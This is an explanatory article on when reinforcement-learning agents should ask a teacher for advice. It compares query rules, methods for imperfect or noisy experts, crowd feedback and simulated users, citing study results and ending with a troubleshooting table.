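### How well simple rules do

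Ilhan and colleagues ran most of these comparisons on small versions of five Atari games, with eight runs of 1.5 million steps for each rule. Trained programs acted as teachers. One student asked for advice when its Q-values were uncertain, one when a state was new to it, and one when it had not received advice about similar states. The table shows averages over the five games relative to early advising. "Learning curve" means the area under the curve of test scores, which is larger when a student learns faster.

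| Rule | Final score, budget 50,000 | Final score, budget 250,000 | Learning curve, budget 50,000 | Learning curve, budget 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −35.0% | −33.0% | −42.4% | −29.9% |
| Random | +5.6% | +15.9% | +13.9% | +37.0% |
| Uncertainty | +9.7% | +12.1% | +17.0% | +40.1% |
| New states | +17.0% | +10.8% | +22.5% | +26.5% |
| New advice | +20.3% | +17.1% | +23.3% | +31.4% |

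Advice helped a lot under every rule. With the smaller budget, choosing which states got advice also seemed to help, but the researchers had tuned the thresholds for that budget separately for each game. When they raised the budget without retuning, random advising came within about one percentage point of the best final score and had the second-best learning curve. Some of the advantage of the more complex rules therefore came from tuning.

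Results also varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. In Asterix, with the smaller budget, early advising scored 23.7 and random advising 16.0. In Breakout, random advising scored 86.8 and early advising 59.8, barely more than the 54.1 of a student without advice. The researchers suggest that following the teacher for many consecutive steps helps in Asterix, while in Breakout much of the advice covers moments when the ball is in flight and the paddle doesn't need to move. A method that beats only one of these simple rules may just suit the game.

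More complex rules can still be worthwhile if the expert isn't always available. When the grid-world teacher arrived only after 25,000 of 100,000 steps, the student that looked for new advice still learned from it with both budgets, while the students that relied on uncertainty or new states did not.

Simple rules for when to ask for advice can also lower a student's score. In *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, students played full Atari games for five million steps with a budget of 25,000 queries. In Q*bert, students without advice scored 3,155 on average, while those advised early scored 2,278 and those advised at random scored 2,529. The best students, which scored 3,814, trained a network to imitate the teacher, asked for advice when that network was uncertain, and reused the imitated advice elsewhere.

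Another version reused advice in the same way but collected it by early advising. It scored 3,764 in Q*bert, so nearly all the improvement over plain early advising came from reuse. By the same comparison, reuse accounted for about 93% of the improvement in Pong and 74% in Seaquest. These shares are rough because each method was run only three times, but a builder with a limited query budget should probably work on reusing advice before refining the choice of questions.

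An agent can also decide when to ask based on its progress instead of its uncertainty. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) introduced SPARQ in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. SPARQ asks when performance has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, and a cooldown follows each question. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program as the expert.

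| Rule | Success | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 61% | 0% |
| Always asking | 100% | 26.6% |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% |
| Random | 100% | 12.6% |

SPARQ matched the success rate of always asking with half as many questions, but asking at random reached the same rate with slightly fewer. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the task. The arm observes the cube's position on the table and has to output a target position, so it essentially has to repeat what it observes, and it can learn this from any question. The paper also doesn't describe a test with the expert switched off, so some of the successes may be the expert's own. SPARQ's rule is sensible, but it should be tested on a harder task.

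### Testing with a faulty expert

A method that works with a perfect expert may fail with an ordinary one. A builder can test for this by replacing a growing share of the expert's answers with wrong ones and noting the share at which advice stops helping. Random and consistent errors are best tested separately, because random errors partly cancel out over many answers, while an expert who is always wrong about the same situation will mislead the agent each time it asks about it.

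*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* reports that advised agents did significantly better than unadvised ones when the adviser's uncertainty was at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but not when it was 0.6 or higher.

Rejecting suspicious advice can also hurt performance. The language-model gate follows advice only if its own value estimates support it. When the researchers corrupted half the answers, this check let through about 47% of the bad advice and 65% of the good. Turning the check off raised the average return slightly, because it had blocked too much good advice. A builder should therefore measure both how much good advice a filter rejects and how much bad advice it stops.

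The most thorough comparison of methods with imperfect experts comes from Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*. They tested five ways of using an expert on four simulated control tasks, all with the same learning algorithm. The experts were conventional controllers that could steer an aircraft in a circle, regulate water tanks, heat a glass furnace or make a two-legged "cheetah" run. The table shows average returns after a million steps, leaving out the highest and lowest quarter of runs. Each method had 50 runs on the cheetah task and 100 on each of the others.

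| Method | How the agent uses the expert | Aircraft | Tanks | Furnace | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | Not at all | −6,099 | 243.1 | 5,406 | 666.9 |
| IBRL | Takes the expert's action or its own, whichever has the higher Q-value | 9,536 | 239.4 | 5,413 | 813.5 |
| JSRL, curriculum | The expert starts each episode and hands over earlier as training goes on | 9,291 | 239.0 | 5,405 | 817.5 |
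| JSRL, warm start | The expert acts alone for the first part of training | 9,651 | 237.2 | 5,409 | 773.5 |
| Residual | Adds a limited correction to the expert's action | 3,211 | 250.4 | 5,424 | 738.8 |
| EDGE | Chooses at random between the two actions, favouring the one that looks safer | 9,409 | 242.7 | 5,416 | 751.2 |

No method won everywhere. Berthelot and colleagues explain the differences by three kinds of failure.

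IBRL can suffer from a "critic blind spot". Wherever the expert's action has the higher Q-value, the agent takes it and gets no new evidence about its own action, even though it needs accurate values for its own actions to improve its policy. The margin rule can cause a similar problem by keeping the agent on the advised action. In the tank task, where the expert was nearly as good as a trained agent, IBRL did slightly worse than learning without an expert. This is only modest evidence of a critic blind spot, because both versions of JSRL scored even lower on that task without choosing actions in this way, and IBRL showed no such loss on the furnace.

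EDGE avoids the blind spot by choosing at random. It scores each action by taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble and subtracting κ times the gap between the highest and lowest. Suppose κ is 1, the estimates for the expert's action range from 5 to 6, and those for the agent's own action range from 4 to 8. The scores are then 5 − 1 = 4 and 4 − 4 = 0, respectively. A softmax with a temperature of 2 gives the expert's action a probability of 88%, so the agent still tries its own action 12% of the time.

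Residual learning fails when the expert's action is too far from the right one for the agent to correct, a problem called "saturation". If the expert sets a control to 0.1 and the agent can change that by at most 0.2, the control can't go above 0.3, even when the right setting is 0.8. This probably explains residual learning's low return with the aircraft. The same limit helps when the expert is good, because the agent matches the expert from the start.

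JSRL with a warm start is vulnerable to "buffer poisoning". It fills the agent's stored experience with the expert's behaviour and then never consults the expert again, so early mistakes stay in the data. It had the highest return with the aircraft when the expert was well tuned. When the researchers altered the controller's settings during training, JSRL's return fell to −6,590, lower than with no expert. EDGE did better, but its return still fell to a poor −4,745.

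Berthelot and colleagues turned these findings into a decision rule. "Plain learner" means the same algorithm without an expert.

| Situation | Recommended | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reaches at least 90% of the plain learner's return, and failure doesn't end the episode | Residual | IBRL |
| Expert reaches at most 60%, and failure doesn't end the episode | IBRL or JSRL curriculum | Residual |
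| Failure can end the episode | JSRL curriculum or EDGE | Residual |
| Expert may be badly tuned during training | JSRL curriculum or EDGE | JSRL warm start |
| Actions or sensor readings will be biased or noisy after training | Residual | No clear case |

The rule is a reasonable starting point, but it is based on the same four tasks it is used to explain and still needs testing on others. It doesn't cover experts between 60% and 90%. The percentages are also meaningless when a return is negative, as the plain learner's was on the aircraft task.

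The researchers also recommend using the expert alone on the tank and furnace tasks, saying that no method beat it on either. But by their own figures, every method beat it on the furnace, scoring more than 5,400 compared with about 4,325 for the expert (80% of the plain learner's return).

These experts are programs that the agent can query without limit. IBRL and EDGE need the expert's action at every step, up to a million queries, so a person with time for five answers couldn't replace the controller. The study helps a builder decide how to use plentiful advice, but not when to ask for it if only a few queries are available. Its method of deliberately degrading the expert is useful with any budget.

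### Noisy answers and several trainers

An agent that receives many unreliable answers can try to filter them. In *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (2020), Wang, Shi and colleagues had people watch a robot while a headset recorded their brain activity. A classifier predicted from the signals whether the person had noticed a mistake, but its accuracy was only 55% to 73% for most participants.

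The robot learns to predict whether each action is good, and asks for feedback only when its confidence is low. It also keeps answers that match its own confident predictions in a second store, the "purified buffer". This works because correct answers tend to agree with one another, while random errors don't. In simulation, the buffer raised the accuracy of the stored answers from 60% to 80% in one case and from 70% to 88% in another.

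When the researchers removed the buffer, the policy learned from feedback did 23% worse with 60% accurate answers and 40% worse with 70% accurate ones. Asking at every step instead of only when unsure cut performance by 55% and 43%, respectively. The experiments had no random baseline, so they don't show how much of that loss came from asking about the wrong states and how much from using up the answers too early.

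With real brain signals, feedback from four of six people helped the robot learn. For the other two, the classifier was right only about 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The buffer also can't catch a consistent mistake. If a person always approves of the same wrong action, the robot will learn to predict that approval and store it as reliable. With only five answers, there is too little agreement for filtering to work.

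Asking several people gives the agent independent opinions, which are useful if it can tell whom to trust. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends policy shaping to multiple trainers whose reliability is unknown. The agent estimates each trainer's reliability from how well their verdicts fit the other trainers' verdicts and its own experience.

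Suppose four trainers are right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The best one calls an action good and the other three call it bad. Their verdicts multiply the odds that the action is good by 9, 0.25, 0.67 and 2.33, for a combined factor of 3.5. The agent should therefore side with the best trainer, partly because when a trainer who is usually wrong calls an action bad, that is evidence that the action is good.

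Erskine and colleagues simulated four trainers with these reliabilities and compared no feedback, feedback on random actions and feedback on the actions with the highest entropy. In one test, the agent gave insulin to simulated people with diabetes. The table shows the percentage of time that blood glucose was in the healthy range during training, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Simulated patient | No feedback | Random actions | Uncertain actions |
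|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 ± 1.4 | 49.5 ± 1.6 | 54.4 ± 1.1 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 ± 3.6 | 69.6 ± 1.9 | 75.6 ± 0.9 |
| Adult | 60.6 ± 4.3 | 80.4 ± 3.7 | 88.6 ± 1.7 |

Random questions provided 71% to 80% of the total benefit, but choosing uncertain actions added 5 to 8 percentage points, a gain of at least four standard errors for each patient. This is unusually good evidence that questions chosen by entropy can be better than random ones, though the advantage depended on the task. In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling into a hole, choosing uncertain actions hardly helped on an open map. On a map with several gates that every route had to pass through, it raised the learning-curve score from 19.1 to 26.4.

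The simulated trainers made their mistakes independently. Real trainers may share the same misunderstanding, and then the agent will wrongly treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. Each question also requires up to four answers, so a fair comparison with a single expert should count every answer.

### What simulated experts hide

Most of these studies used programs as experts, which makes it possible to repeat an experiment hundreds of times. But a program answers immediately, never gets tired and interprets every question as the builder intended.

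*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses "realistic" simulated users that copy the behaviour of people in an earlier trial who judged an agent's actions in a simple driving task. These users are available for 27% of requests and judge correctly 48% of the time. If unanswered requests count towards the budget, an agent with five questions would receive an average of 1.3 verdicts, about 0.65 of them correct. It would have a 21% chance of receiving none.

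People may teach an agent better by recommending actions than by judging them. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared ten people who judged an agent's actions with another ten who recommended actions. Those who recommended actions were more accurate, gave more advice per episode and were willing to help for longer.

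A simulated expert can hide at least four problems:

- **Delay.** If an agent makes ten decisions per second and a person takes two seconds to answer, the agent is 20 steps further on when the answer arrives. It has to pause or attach the answer to the original state.
- **Fatigue.** Bignold and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a stream of questions left people frustrated and bored. Some reported that they lost track of what they were teaching.
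- **Inconsistency.** People change their minds, learn about the task as they watch and tend to praise more than they criticise.
- **Misread questions.** A person may think "oxygen low" means below half when the agent's predicate means below a tenth. The answer is then reasonable but applies to the wrong states.

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) recommends building such traits into simulated users, including occasional unlikely behaviour. The builder still has to know how common each trait is, which requires at least a small trial with real people.

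When testing whether the questions helped, the builder can ask some of them twice, well apart, to check how reliable the answers are. If an expert choosing between two actions is right 90% of the time, and the two answers are independent, they will agree 82% of the time. A much lower rate suggests unreliable answers. A high rate doesn't prove that the answers are right, because an expert who has misread a question will probably misread it again. Asking experts to explain a few answers is a better way to catch misread questions.

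### Symptoms and likely causes

A log of every question, its time, the uncertainty score, the answer and how often the agent later followed it will reveal most problems.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses up its budget early | The threshold is too low, or the agent is uncertain about everything at first | Set a schedule, a stricter percentile or a cooldown |
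| The agent leaves most of its budget unused | The threshold is too high, or the agent is confident in a poor policy | Ask some questions about random or unadvised states |
| The agent keeps asking about similar states | Its score doesn't fall after an answer, or the advice covers too few states | Skip states that advice already covers, group similar states or ask for a broader condition |
| Return falls when advice stops | The expert was doing the work, or the agent had too little practice of its own | Phase advice out gradually and test without it during training |
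| Return is high but the agent ignores the advice | The advice is wrong or unnecessary, or the agent has found a loophole in the reward | Compare with no advice and measure progress in the task itself |
| The agent follows the advice but return is low | A rule is wrong or too broad, or the agent can't outgrow it | Remove one rule at a time and check that its influence fades |
| Always asking does worse than never asking | The expert is poor, or advice crowds out practice | Check the expert's own return, then lower the budget |
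| Random states work as well as chosen ones | The task has few distinct states, each answer covers many of them, or the score is uninformative | Use random states, or test another score on a harder task |
| Results are good with a program but poor with people | Answers are late, tired, inconsistent or based on a misreading | Pause for answers, repeat some questions and ask people to explain their choices |
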